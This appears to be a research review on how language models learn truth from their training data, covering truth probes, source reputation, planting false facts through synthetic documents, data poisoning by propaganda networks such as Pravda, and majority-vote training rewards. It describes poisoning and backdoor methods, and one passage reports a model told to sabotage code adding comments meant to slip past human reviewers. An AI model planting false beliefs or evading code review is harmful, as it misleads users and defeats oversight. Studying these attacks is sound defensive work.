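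The finding that models don't prefer the truth over coherent errors is more likely to hold for large models. If a true system and a coherent false one are equally common and equally easy to learn, and nothing in the text distinguishes their authors, the training loss doesn't favor the true one, whatever the model's size. But those conditions are hard to find outside an experiment, because false beliefs differ from true ones in who holds them, how often people repeat them and how easily they fit with everything else.

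Correct answers in mathematics also have an unusual advantage over false ones, because a few rules generate them all and make them easier to compress. Birthdays follow no such rules, so the true dates are as hard to compress as randomly chosen false ones. *The Cost of Compression* (2026) models memory for facts like these, which are independent of one another. It proves that a learner with limited memory must make errors even about facts it has seen in training, because it has to compress them.

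Experiments with fine-tuned models, which have already learned some mathematics, also suggest that the type of error matters. *Understanding the Effect of Noise in LLM Training Data* (Havrilla and Iyer, 2024) compared errors inserted into finished worked solutions with errors that carried through the later steps. The models tolerated large amounts of the first kind but did much worse with smaller amounts of the second. Such an error is coherent only within its own solution, so the study does not test the effect of a false rule shared by many documents. In *Shape of Thought* (2025), a model with 2 billion parameters tolerated a training set in which a quarter of the worked solutions were flawed. Even when all the solutions were flawed, its accuracy fell by only 9 percentage points. Both studies measure how much existing skill a model keeps after training on bad examples, whereas Krestnikov's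 models had to learn the subject from contradictory text.

Kalai and colleagues note that training a pretrained model to be an assistant reduces some of the errors it picked up from the corpus, such as common misconceptions and conspiracy theories. A pretrained model that shows no preference between a truth and a popular falsehood may therefore learn from this later training to usually state the truth.

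Another of Krestnikov's experiments added checks that tied an answer produced by a false rule to a calculation of a different type, where the error would cause a mismatch. Pair accuracy rose from about 47% to 71% in models with 3.5 million parameters, and from 51% to 60.5% in models with 86 million. Krestnikov did not measure the summed share for this condition, so some of the gain may not reflect a real preference. Still, many real falsehoods are similarly tied to other facts. A document that misdates a war by ten years conflicts with other documents about the treaty, the generals' ages and the elections that followed, and its author would have to change all of these to make the false date fit.

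## How models learn to separate true text from false text

An article that gets one thing wrong may well get others wrong too. A model could therefore predict text better by tracking whether a document has been accurate so far, even though nobody has told it which statements are true. Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, call the underlying assumption the truth co-occurrence hypothesis: true statements tend to appear alongside other true statements, and false statements alongside other false ones.

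They looked for this pattern in 2,913 news articles in which annotators had labeled each event by whether the article presented it as having happened. About 2.1% of the mentions with a definite label were "certain-false," and two mentions from the same article were both certain-false about twice as often as expected by chance. But an accurate report that a planned strike did not take place would also count as "false," so the clusters may consist of denials rather than errors.

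### What a model gains by noticing errors

Ravfogel and colleagues built a small artificial corpus to find out what a model could learn from clustering. Each text contains two subjects, each followed by an attribute, such as "capital of France, Paris, Churchill's nationality, British." Both attributes are correct with probability ρ; otherwise, both are picked at random.

Suppose ρ is 0.8 and there are very many possible attributes. A model that has memorized the facts but ignores the first pair can do no better than give the correct second attribute a probability of about 0.8. A model that checks the first pair can tell which kind of text it is reading, because a random attribute is hardly ever correct. It can then be almost certain of the second attribute in accurate texts and spread its probability widely in the others. The average reduction in loss, in bits, approaches:

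H(ρ) = −ρ log₂ρ − (1 − ρ) log₂(1 − ρ)

This is 0.72 bits when ρ is 0.8. It peaks at 1 bit when half the texts are accurate and falls to 0.08 bits when 99% are.

The researchers trained a one-layer transformer, the standard type of network for language models. After a subject and an attribute, the layer adds a vector (a list of numbers) for the attribute it has stored with the subject and subtracts one for the attribute in the text. If the attributes match, the two vectors largely cancel and leave a shorter vector. A normalization step then rescales every vector to the same length, which magnifies what remains in the short ones, including the prediction for the second attribute. The model's prediction is therefore more confident after a true pair than after a false one.

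The same rescaling separates true and false texts along a direction in the network's internal activations, called a truth direction. A probe, a simple classifier that reads a property from those activations, can then tell the true texts from the false ones. Ravfogel and colleagues prove that, in a simplified version of the network, no linear probe could do this at the first attribute without the normalization step.

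Training the whole network on 512 subjects with ρ at 0.99 produced two phases of learning. Within about 1,000 batches of examples, the network had memorized the facts, and it gave the correct attribute a probability near 1 even in false texts. A probe could separate true from false only after about 7,500 batches, or roughly a million examples. At about the same time, the network's predictions in false texts became less confident. The network had to store the facts before it could detect a mismatch with them. The second phase started later when errors were rarer and did not occur when there were no errors.

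In this corpus, "true" means only that an attribute usually appears with a subject, and the false attributes are random. Suppose instead that every inaccurate text drew on the same alternative set of facts, in which the capital of France is always Rome and Churchill is always Spanish. A model that ignored the first pair in a text would divide its probability between two answers for the next, while a model that used the first pair could predict which answer follows. The reduction in loss is again H(ρ). Training therefore favors separating the two kinds of text just as much when the falsehoods are coherent, but the separation does not identify which kind is true.

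### Signs of the same learning in pretrained models

Ravfogel and colleagues also tested Llama 3 8B, a pretrained model, on sentences about which languages people speak. The correct answer to the next sentence was 4.55 times less probable after two false sentences than after two true ones. Shifting the model's activations along the truth direction tended to raise the probability of the correct answer, even after false sentences.

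They then examined saved versions of Pythia-6.9B, an open model, from different points in its training. The probe score measures how well a classifier could tell whether the preceding statements were true, with 0.5 for chance and 1 for perfect:

| Training step | Facts completed correctly | Probe score |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.47 |
| 3,000 | 24% | 0.59 |
| 20,000 | 66% | 0.75 |
| 80,000 | 82% | 0.80 |
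| 143,000 | 88% | 0.83 |

In Pythia, the two kinds of learning overlapped, and the truth signal built up gradually over many layers. The researchers found no evidence that normalization produced the signal. Large models therefore seem to behave like the small one, but they may not use the same mechanism.

Later work has made it less clear what a truth direction represents. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026), probes trained on simple factual statements were nearly perfect from the fourth layer on. But between layers 4 and 10 they classified negated statements backwards, so "Paris is not in France" would pass as true. We would expect this if those layers encoded only that Paris and France belong together. The probes handled negation well in the middle layers.

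Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, trained probes on several kinds of truth and found that they transferred well between facts about the world and facts about fiction. Such a probe can classify both "Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor" and "Water boils at 100°C at sea level" as true. Frodo is fictional, so the two sentences are alike in agreeing with the relevant body of text. The same probes did little better than chance at detecting when a model had abandoned its own answer to agree with a user. A probe trained on all the kinds of data together did well on each, so a general truth direction exists. However, pushing the model along that direction slightly worsened its answers, which suggests that the model may not rely on it.

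### Authors with something in common

In the artificial corpus, a model has to find an error before it can become less confident. People often judge a page by its tone or publisher before checking anything on it. Joshi, Rando and colleagues (2023), in *Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models*, had already proposed that language models learn to do something similar. Under this hypothesis, a model groups authors who share features, such as a formal style, into truthful and untruthful "personas", then infers from the context which persona is writing. It would group a health agency that is right about vaccines with an encyclopedia that is right about history, even though they cover different subjects.

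"Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models" reports tests of Alpaca, an early assistant model, on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that people often answer with popular misconceptions. A probe could predict better than chance whether the model's answer would be truthful, using only its activations after it had read the question. Fine-tuning on truthful answers to some of the questions raised the share of truthful answers to the others from 39% to 74%, even though the two sets of questions covered unrelated facts. Fine-tuning on untruthful answers lowered the share to 10%, and fine-tuning on ordinary trivia did not raise it.

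Some of this improvement may have come from learning patterns in the test questions. Joshi and colleagues point out that many TruthfulQA questions contain a false assumption, so "no" is often the correct answer. On a separate collection of misconceptions, truthful fine-tuning raised the score only from 54% to 59%, which is within the margin of error. Untruthful fine-tuning clearly lowered the score, to 31%.

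Joshi and colleagues also trained a small network on equations written by simulated authors. Each operator had two possible readings, such as addition and subtraction, and the researchers randomly chose one to call true. Some authors used the true readings at least 80% of the time, and others at most 20%. When given equations in which a new author used the true readings of three operators, the network predicted that the author would also use the true reading of a fourth. When the authors did not form such groups, its predictions followed no clear pattern.

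As in Andreas's toy encyclopedia, the network had learned to tell the groups apart but not which one was right. Joshi and colleagues acknowledge that the features that unite truthful authors may be spurious. They also found that probes could recover both the true and the false answer from the network's activations, whichever kind of author was writing. If large models also compute both answers, fine-tuning might only need to change which one they output. This would help explain why a few examples can make a model more truthful on unrelated questions.

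### How sources gain a reputation

Pretrained models already favor some kinds of text when they learn new facts. For *Formality is Favored*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2024) invented 1,000 people and wrote conflicting biographies of them in different styles. After fine-tuning on newspaper-style and novel-style biographies, Llama 2 7B gave the newspaper version the higher probability in 64% of comparisons. It favored newspaper style over social media style in 61%, and correct spelling over poor spelling in 60%. It favored newspaper and scientific-report styles about equally.

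Li and colleagues suspected that models favor features that mark agreement with the rest of the corpus. To test this, they invented two groups of newspapers, A and B, that contradicted each other. For some of the people described, nine neutral biographies supported A's version and one supported B's. For others, the corpus contained only the two conflicting versions, and the model came to favor A for these people too. When the neutral biographies supported A and B equally, the model had almost no preference. The researchers also reversed the model's original preference for newspaper style over novel style by making most of the neutral biographies agree with the novels.

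Nine copies of a single error would have the same effect, building trust in any newspaper that repeated it.

A model can also learn more from a source whose earlier statements were accurate. Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023), in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, fine-tuned Pythia-2.8B on definitions such as "xyz is Cleopatra," each labeled with one of two random strings. Definitions with the first string agreed with the answers to questions elsewhere in the training data, and those with the second contradicted them. The model then trained on new definitions, each with one of the two strings, but no questions. It later answered questions about the new names more accurately when their definitions had the first string, even though nothing in the second round had rewarded it for treating the strings differently.

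The effect was small. In one test, definitions with a new string did better than those with the reliable string, and the researchers could not explain why. In a variant where the strings were right for only 95% of the people, the model relied more on the string than on whether a definition fit the answers. A model could therefore accept a false claim from a source with a good record even where the training data contradicted it.

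More recently, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, gave 13 open models prompts in which fictional sources disagreed. Overall, the models favored government agencies, then newspapers, then individuals and social media users. But when the same social media user's claim appeared twice, every model favored it over the government agency's claim. Repetition shifted preferences by about 30 percentage points on average, almost as much as when a second user made the same claim in a separate table. When both users' names appeared above a single copy of the claim, the shift was only 6 points. The models responded mainly to repeated text, not to the number of people making the claim.

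The models in that study had to choose an answer without reasoning first, so the results may not hold for models that can reason before answering. Fine-tuning one of the smaller models and telling it to consider credibility removed most of the effect. Ahdritz and Kleiman found that the order of the sources also affects some models, with Llama models tending to favor the first source and GPT-4o often favoring the last.

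### Consistent authors, inconsistent majority

A model that follows the majority has another problem, even if every author in the corpus is consistent. Suppose three engineers disagree about a collapsed bridge. Let p be "the bridge was overloaded" and q be "its cables were corroded."

| | p | q | p and q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Author 1 | yes | yes | yes |
| Author 2 | yes | no | no |
| Author 3 | no | yes | no |
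| Majority | yes | yes | no |

Each author's answers are consistent, but a majority accepts p, a majority accepts q, and a majority rejects "p and q." Philosophers call this a discursive dilemma. A model that copied the frequencies would give the three statements probabilities of 2/3, 2/3 and 1/3, which are coherent as probabilities. Taking the more probable answer to each question separately, as greedy decoding does, produces the contradiction.

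Betz and Richardson (2022), in *Judgment aggregation, discursive dilemma and reflective equilibrium*, looked for this effect in 120 small language models. They trained each model on texts by 5, 15 or 25 simulated authors, each with a consistent ranking of items, such as tennis players by height. When most authors had expressed a view on a comparison, the model's confidence in it was close to the share of authors who agreed with it. Some models violated up to one in five of the tested constraints of the form "if A is taller than B and B is taller than C, then A is taller than C."

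Models trained on text by authors whose combined votes were less consistent tended to be less consistent themselves. The correlation was 0.54, which accounts for about 29% of the variation, so voting is probably not the only cause. The test for violations was also stricter than probability theory requires. It would count a violation if a model gave a probability of 2/3 to each of "A is taller than B," "B is taller than C" and "C is taller than A," although three authors who were each consistent could produce those frequencies.

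Betz and Richardson then had the models write out the consequences of their own beliefs and trained them on the resulting texts. In one group, violations fell from about 15% to less than 4%. Further training on the original corpus brought no comparable improvement. But the simulated rankings had no correct answer, so the experiment could not show whether the models became more accurate.

The bridge shows why they might not. If Author 2 is right, the majority is correct about p and about "p and q," and wrong only about q. Rejecting q would make all three answers consistent and true. Accepting "p and q" would also make them consistent, but only the answer about p would be correct.

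A model that learns personas can avoid the dilemma by first inferring which author is writing, because each author is consistent. But a truthful persona combines many authors who disagree on some questions, and their majority view can contain the same kind of contradiction.

### When the largest group is the accurate one

Clustering can identify accurate text when accurate authors agree with one another and inaccurate ones don't. But believers in a conspiracy theory also agree with one another and cite the same sources, so agreement within a group doesn't distinguish their writing from that of scientists on the same subject. A model may still favor the scientific writing if it is more common in the corpus or agrees better with text on other subjects, though neither makes it true.

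Even a group that deserves its good reputation can be wrong about particular subjects. *Whom to Trust About the Unseen* (2026) describes an earlier benchmark, Learn2Discern, that highlighted this core limitation of giving each source a single rating. If newspapers are usually right about dates and places but repeat a popular myth about nutrition, a model that has learned to treat newspaper style as a sign of truth will favor the myth as much as the dates.

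People can also copy the features that lead models to treat text as reliable. A false story in polished newspaper prose has the style that Li and colleagues found models favor, even if no newspaper published it. Krasheninnikov and colleagues warn that conspiracy theories and common misunderstandings could mislead models in this way if enough text appears to support them.

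## False facts planted through many consistent documents

Researchers can measure how much supporting text it takes to mislead a model by supplying the text themselves. In the usual experiment, called synthetic document fine-tuning, one language model writes thousands of news articles, textbook passages and other documents that all treat a false claim as true, and a second model trains on them. Wang, Griffin and colleagues (2025) studied the technique with safety uses in mind, such as overwriting a model's dangerous knowledge with harmless errors, in *Modifying LLM Beliefs with Synthetic Document Finetuning*, work led by the AI company Anthropic.

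The experiments also show the effect of coherence alone. All the documents about a claim derive from one invented account, so their agreement is no evidence that the claim is true.

### How deep the planted beliefs went

Wang and colleagues trained Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of Anthropic's smaller models, on 40,000 documents for each false claim. Some claims concerned recent events, while others were absurd, such as that the results of mathematical expressions depend on where you are. The trained models tended to give the false answer to open-ended questions about a claim. They were more accurate when asked which of two accounts, one true and one false, was more likely, especially if the claim was implausible. After training on documents in which gravity follows an inverse cube law, Haiku used that law to solve a physics problem but rejected it in the direct comparison.

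In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) tested whether models do more than repeat such beliefs. They planted 24 false claims, one at a time, in Llama 3.3 70B, an open model. One was that cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F. They then asked the model to write code for a smart oven, describe safety rules in commercial bakeries, and estimate a bakery's budget for maintaining equipment. A second model judged whether each response fit the false claim or the truth. Models used most of the planted claims in tasks like these, but used the most implausible ones less often.

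The trained models also stuck to most of the claims when challenged. Slocum and colleagues told the models that they had just learned something false and should answer from common sense, asked them to find the errors in a text that contained the claim, and had another model argue against it for four turns. The trained models often argued back, citing details from the invented account. Models that had only read the claim in a prompt also used it in their answers, but often abandoned it when challenged. Longer reasoning made no consistent difference in Qwen3-32B, although the experiment stopped at about 1,200 tokens.

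The researchers then looked inside the models. A probe that had learned to separate ordinary true statements from false ones classified most planted claims as true, and the facts they had replaced as false. For a harder test, Slocum and colleagues planted 20 false and 20 true claims in a smaller model and trained probes specifically to find the false ones. The results depended on the kind of claim:

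| Kind of claim | Example | Under challenge | Specially trained probes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event after the training data end | Indonesia withdrew its application to join the BRICS group in January 2025 | Mostly held | Missed all of them |
| Earlier event | The golfer Dustin Johnson rejected a move to the LIV tour in 2022 | Mostly held | Missed three of five |
| Subtle technical falsehood | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air | Mostly held | Detected them |
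| Egregious falsehood | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | Fragile | Detected them |

A probe that detects a planted claim does not prove that the model disbelieves it. The synthetic documents contained more words expressing surprise than ordinary web pages, and Slocum and colleagues suspect their probes partly relied on traces of this difference.

### Fitting one another and fitting everything else

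These results involve two kinds of coherence. The planted documents are consistent with one another, but they vary in how well they fit the rest of what the model has learned.

Consistency among the documents helps a claim take hold. Slocum and colleagues started with documents that were vague and sometimes contradicted the invented account. Removing the contradictions made the models believe the claim substantially more, and so did stating it more directly. Making the documents more realistic mattered much less, and it made little difference whether they cited well-known institutions, fictional ones or none. This seems to conflict with the finding by Li and colleagues that models favor newspaper style, but their models had to choose between different versions of a biography. When every document tells the same story, a source's reputation matters less because there are no competing versions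 to choose between.

With the total fixed at 40,000 documents, making them more varied had little effect on answers to direct questions but greatly increased the use of the claim in indirect tasks. Documents that differ in form but agree in content look like independent accounts, and most deduplication software would probably keep them.

The second kind of coherence explains much of why some claims were easier to plant than others. A different law of gravity would conflict with the length of the year and the orbits of the planets, while few other facts depend on whether a golfer changed tours. Before planting each claim, Slocum and colleagues measured the probability the model assigned to the false answer relative to the true one. This relative probability accounted for about 60% of the variation in success among the 24 claims on most of their tests. Most claims took hold with between 2,000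 and 10,000 documents, but the egregious ones continued to benefit from more.

A model's existing knowledge protects it against planted falsehoods, but least when a false claim is plausible and has few connections to anything else. For events after the training data end, that knowledge can even make the false version seem more likely than the truth. Wang and colleagues chose surprising events for this category, such as the December 2024 crash of a Jeju Air plane at Muan airport in South Korea, which killed 179 of the 181 people on board. In the false version, the plane landed safely. Models sometimes favored the false versions before training on any planted documents, probably because these were more ordinary than the real events.

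A claim is harder to train into a model when it contradicts what the model's corpus made probable, even if the corpus was wrong. A true account that contradicted a widespread misconception could be as hard to train in as a false account of gravity. The main experiments replaced truths with falsehoods, so they don't show how hard it would be to correct a misconception.

More capable models were not more resistant either. Wang and colleagues found that belief in the egregious claims stayed roughly constant across three Claude models of increasing capability, and Slocum and colleagues found that it stayed level or rose with model size. All these models date from 2025 or earlier. A model can also act on a claim that it rejects when asked. Wang and colleagues planted the claim that human reviewers always skip code that follows a certain kind of comment. A model instructed to sabotage code sometimes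 added such comments, although it nearly always identified the claim as false in the direct comparison.

The experiments on Llama favored the planted claims by concentrating false documents at the end of training, where they made up half of the data. At about 500 tokens each, 40,000 documents contain 20 million tokens, or two millionths of a 10-trillion-token corpus. The experiments therefore measure how well a model's knowledge withstands concentrated exposure to false documents. The same documents scattered through pretraining might have much less effect.

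### When the rest of the model's knowledge gives way

A planted claim can also change a model's other beliefs that conflict with it. In *What happens when you train models on false facts*, a 3-billion-parameter model adjusted related beliefs to fit the planted claim, but it also changed unrelated ones. An 8-billion-parameter model mostly kept its unrelated beliefs but did not always adjust the related ones.

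In *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) found similar damage in Qwen3-8B. After training on 10,000 documents about a single false claim, models became worse at telling real things from invented ones, such as a made-up river.

In the main experiment, the researchers trained one model on documents about thousands of false claims, with the relevant claim in a labeled slot before each document. They then put new claims in the slot and counted how often the model acted on a claim without mentioning that it came from the prompt. On simple questions, this rate rose from 9% for the original model to 65% after training on 100 claims and 86% after 10,000. The model had learned to fit its answers to whatever claim it received, even when the claim conflicted with its earlier knowledge. However, it gave up these claims under pressure more readily than models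 trained at length on one claim. The new claims came from the same generator as the training claims, and the rate was lower on two public collections of false facts.

Tian and Rizoiu (2026), in *Misinformation Without Triggers*, found a much larger gap between models' direct answers and their behavior in a game. They trained eight models on statements such as "The capital of France is Berlin," with 1,000 statements for each false capital. In direct comparisons, the models preferred the false capital 95.8% to 100% of the time. In the game, each model answered seven yes-or-no questions about whether a country's capital was among four named cities, and a fixed program used the answers to pick one of eight city cards. The program picked the false capital only 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points more often than with models given matched truthful training.

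The training statements may explain part of this. They repeatedly named the false capital but did not describe a world in which Berlin was the capital of France. Slocum and colleagues had found that varied documents matter most for indirect uses. The claims were also far less plausible than most in the earlier study.

Correcting the models did not always undo the harm. In one of Tian and Rizoiu's experiments, false statements replaced the true ones in the added training text. After further training on the true capitals, the models again preferred them at least 96.4% of the time, but the program picked the right card in only 10.8% of games, below the 12.5% expected by chance. With models that had received the same correction but had never seen the false statements, it picked the right card in 88.4% of games. When the false statements had appeared alongside the true ones, accuracy after correction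 was 82.7%, so keeping the truth in the training text seems to limit the damage. These results come from one model and a few training runs.

Tian and Rizoiu also used real misinformation from Australia's 2019–20 bushfires. Police had reported that 183 people in New South Wales faced legal action over fire-related offenses, 24 of them on charges of deliberately lighting fires. Facebook posts turned this into 183 arrests for arson. Of the 36 accounts of the fires that models generated after training on these posts, 15 included arson arrests, compared with 3 of 36 after training on corrected posts and 1 of 36 after neutral text. Only seven of the 15 gave the number as 183, while others gave 133, 18 or 13, so an audit that searched only for 183 would have missed more than half of the false accounts.

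### The Pravda network

In March 2025, NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, reported that a network of pro-Russian websites called Pravda was influencing chatbots. The network had 150 domains and had published about 3.6 million articles, according to The Decoder's *Russian fake news network floods western AI chatbots*. In NewsGuard's tests, leading chatbots repeated the network's false claims 33.5% of the time, identified them as disinformation 48.2% of the time, and gave inconclusive answers 18.2% of the time.

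The sites agree with one another because they share sources. NewsGuard found that they produce no original content and republish material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers, according to Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025).

A peer-reviewed reply, *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, reports much lower figures. In April 2025, its researchers asked four chatbots 13 questions several times each, from Manchester and Bern. Of the 416 answers, 21 (5%) supported a false claim and 34 (8%) cited a Pravda site. Only four cited a Pravda site to support a false claim. The researchers criticize NewsGuard for withholding its full set of questions, choosing obscure ones, and counting answers that had flagged a claim as disinformation. The last criticism seems inconsistent with the published breakdown, which lists such answers separately.

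The reply attributes the citations to data voids, subjects on which a search engine finds little reliable material. All 34 citations appeared in answers to ten narrow questions, while three questions about widely debunked claims produced none. The researchers argue that deliberate manipulation would have affected all kinds of questions. But planted articles would also have the most effect on subjects nobody else has written about, so the pattern fits both explanations. The researchers also acknowledge that someone can create a data void on purpose. Their sample is smaller than it seems, because the 416 answers came from only 13 questions, each asked 32 times.

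Neither audit can show that the articles changed a model's parameters, because a chatbot with access to a search engine can repeat a page it has just retrieved. Misleading a chatbot through retrieval takes far fewer documents than doing so through training. In *Is Deep Research Reliable?* (2026), AI research systems never reached a particular false conclusion without misleading documents. With one such document, they reached it 54.7% of the time on average, and with five, only 58.3%. If the Pravda articles reached users this way, the network's size mattered mainly because a larger network was more likely to contain a page that matched an obscure question.

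DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026) found evidence that the articles had also reached Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that many developers use for training data. The archive held about 40,000 pages from the network's English-language site by November 2025, compared with 37 a year earlier. That is a tiny number next to the roughly 2 billion items in a single monthly crawl, and developers filter the archive before training. DFRLab could not test the effect on a model, because the large pretrained model available to it was trained on text from no later than December 2023, before most of the articles existed.

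Tests of older propaganda gave mixed results. The same model could complete an article from RT, a Russian state outlet, almost word for word, and Common Crawl had archived that article at least 17 times in 2023. But DFRLab could not get the model to reproduce anything from Doppelgänger, another Russian operation, although Common Crawl held nearly 10,000 pages from one of its sites. Reciting an article also doesn't show that a model treats its claims as true, since models can recite novels too. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) concludes that public discussion pages could carry planted text into training data, but that researchers need to estimate how much of it survives crawling and filtering.

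DFRLab also warns that as few as 250 malicious documents can compromise a large model, but that figure comes from research on backdoors, which are hidden behaviors that a trigger in the prompt sets off. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) found that planting a backdoor depends on the absolute number of malicious documents rather than their share of the training data. It remains unclear whether this also holds for false claims that compete with true ones.

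There is stronger evidence that state media in general can influence models through training. In *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) combined pretraining experiments with audits of commercial chatbots. The models were asked questions in Chinese about China's leaders, institutions and politics. According to a companion page, *How state coordinated media exposure during pretraining shapes model responses*, further training on 6,400 state-scripted documents made Llama 2 13B's answers more favorable to the Chinese government in about 80% of comparisons. Training on general web text had a smaller effect in the same direction, so the scripted documents probably do not account for the whole shift. The comparisons also measured favorability rather than accuracy, and a favorable answer may be accurate.

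## Agreement among a model's own answers as a truth signal and a training reward

A developer who cannot trace a claim to its sources can ask the model the same question several times. A model that has learned nothing about the subject will often give different answers, while one that has learned an answer will mostly repeat it. Coherence here means agreement among repeated answers, except in forecasting, where it means that a model's probabilities are consistent with one another. Some researchers use this agreement to flag answers that are probably wrong, and others reward the model for it in training.

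### Spread as a warning

In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) looked for what they call confabulations, which are wrong answers that change arbitrarily with the random seed. When they asked a model what the drug sotorasib targets, it sometimes correctly answered KRAS G12C and sometimes answered KRAS G12D.

Counting different strings would exaggerate the disagreement, since "Paris" and "It's Paris" are the same answer. Their program therefore samples ten answers and has a language model compare them, putting two answers in the same group if each implies the other. It then computes the entropy of the groups, which measures how widely the answers are spread:

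semantic entropy = −Σ P(c) log P(c)

Here P(c) is the probability that an answer falls in group c. If all ten answers mean the same thing, the entropy is 0. If five share one meaning, three share another and two share a third, it is 1.03. If all ten differ in meaning, it is 2.30.

Farquhar and colleagues measured how often a wrong answer had higher entropy than a right one, so a score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Across 30 combinations of models and question sets, semantic entropy averaged 0.79. Entropy computed without grouping answers by meaning averaged 0.69, as did a classifier trained on labeled examples of the model's right and wrong answers. Semantic entropy can raise false alarms, for example when some answers give a full date and others only the year.

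The method cannot detect an error that the model repeats. A model that has learned a popular misconception may give it in ten answers out of ten, and its entropy would then be 0, the same as that of a model that is right every time. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge this and limit their claims to arbitrary errors. The method would probably also miss the error in the models that Slocum and colleagues trained to believe that cakes bake at 450°F.

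A model can often repeat the same error across its answers to a question. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) analyzed 265,000 answers that 53 people in a graduate computer science course had collected, mostly from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and its two smaller versions, with 50 answers sampled per question. Some questions came from GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions with four options, and others from AIME, a mathematics competition whose answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999.

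Agreement predicted correctness only weakly, with a rank correlation of 0.20 to 0.38 on GPQA and 0.31 to 0.59 on AIME. The correlation was higher on AIME for every model and prompt. This fits the earlier result that accidental agreement is rarer when there are more possible answers, although the two tests also differ in other ways.

The largest model's answers agreed with each other the most, and their agreement was the least informative. In 77% of its GPQA results, at least 80% of the samples gave the same answer, and 48% of those answers were wrong. For more than a quarter of the questions, everyone who tried them got a confident wrong answer. Some of the agreement was about an option's position more than its content. When Ding shuffled the options, one smaller model's most common answer kept the same content on only 35% of questions.

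A few GPQA questions may have faulty answer keys. These error rates also may not apply to current models, because GPT-4.1 dates from April 2025 and does not reason at length before answering. Agreement could still save computation, since a program that stopped sampling once the answers agreed would have needed 60% fewer samples with no loss of accuracy.

### Forecasts that contradict one another

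Asking related questions can expose errors that repeating one question would miss. If a model gives the Democrats a 60% chance of winning an election and the Republicans 60% as well, at least one forecast is too high, and nobody has to wait for the election to find out. Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, built ten checks of this kind. They measured inconsistency as the profit a trader could guarantee by betting against the forecaster. If a model gives a claim the probability a and its negation the probability b, the guaranteed profit is:

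−2 log(√(a(1 − b)) + √((1 − a)b))

This is 0 when a and b add up to 1, about 0.01 for forecasts of 0.5 and 0.6, and about 0.04 when both are 0.6.

Paleka and colleagues then compared each forecaster's inconsistency with its Brier score, the average squared difference between its probabilities and what happened. Low scores are better on both measures, so a positive correlation means that more consistent forecasters were more accurate. They used one set of questions from forecasting websites and another that a language model had written from news articles:

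| Check | What it requires | Correlation, forecasting websites | Correlation, news articles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional | P(A) × P(B given A) = P(A and B) | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| Paraphrase | A reworded question gets the same probability | 0.57 | 0.13 |
| Negation | P(A) + P(not A) = 1 | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| All ten together | | 0.62 | 0.49 |

As Paleka and colleagues point out, a forecaster can pass the negation and paraphrase checks by answering 50% to everything, which requires no knowledge. It would fail the conditional check, because half of 50% is 25%, not the 50% it would answer. This may help explain why that check was the best guide to accuracy. The correlations come from a small group of forecasters, and they arise partly because better models tend to be both more accurate and more consistent.

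Paleka and colleagues tested whether consistency itself helps by having a program adjust GPT-4o mini's forecasts until they no longer contradicted one another on a given check. The forecasts became more consistent on that check, but they did not reliably become more consistent on the other checks or more accurate. A program can remove a contradiction between two forecasts without identifying which one was wrong. They also cite a 2023 study by Raj and colleagues that found little or no correlation between giving the same answer to reworded questions and giving true answers on TruthfulQA. A model can repeat the popular misconceptions in that test however the question is worded.

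### Rewarding the majority answer

*Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality* (2023) describes an early method that trains a model on pairs of responses to prefer the one that is probably more factual. The version that needs no reference text ranks responses by how consistently the model gives the same answers when asked again about their claims. The paper also notes the known danger that a model trained this way can earn a high reward by exploiting quirks of the reward.

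Later methods repeat this process continuously, so that the model supplies new labels as it changes. Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *TTRL*, short for test-time reinforcement learning, sample 64 answers to each question and treat the most common one as correct. An answer earns a reward of 1 if it matches and 0 if it doesn't, and training makes rewarded answers more likely. The models trained on the questions of each test, without the correct answers, and then took the same test:

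| Model | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 12.9% → 40.2% | 46.7% → 83.4% | 29.1% → 27.7% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 7.9% → 24.0% | 55.8% → 83.2% | 33.2% → 37.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4.6% → 10.0% | 48.6% → 63.7% | 30.8% → 34.1% |

The gains in mathematics are large, but the Qwen figures probably overstate the majority vote's contribution, because Qwen models also improve when researchers give them rewards unrelated to correctness. Llama improved less. On GPQA, where wrong answers can easily agree because each question has four options, one model got slightly worse.

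If a model answers a two-option question correctly with probability 0.6, the majority of 11 independent samples is right with probability about 0.75, as with the jury of 11. For a model that answers correctly with probability 0.4, the majority is right with probability about 0.25. Training on the majority answer will therefore tend to push the first model toward always being right and the second toward always being wrong. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) gives a proof that under a majority-vote reward, the probability of the model's most likely answer converges to 1, whether or not that answer is true.

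Average accuracy can still rise. Suppose a model has a 0.6 chance of being right on each of 70 questions and a 0.4 chance on each of 30 others. Training it to always give its most common answer to each question would raise its accuracy from 54% to 70%. With 40 questions of the first kind and 60 of the second, the same training would lower accuracy from 48% to 40%. In both cases the model would then answer each question the same way every time, so its semantic entropy would be 0 on every question and would no longer distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

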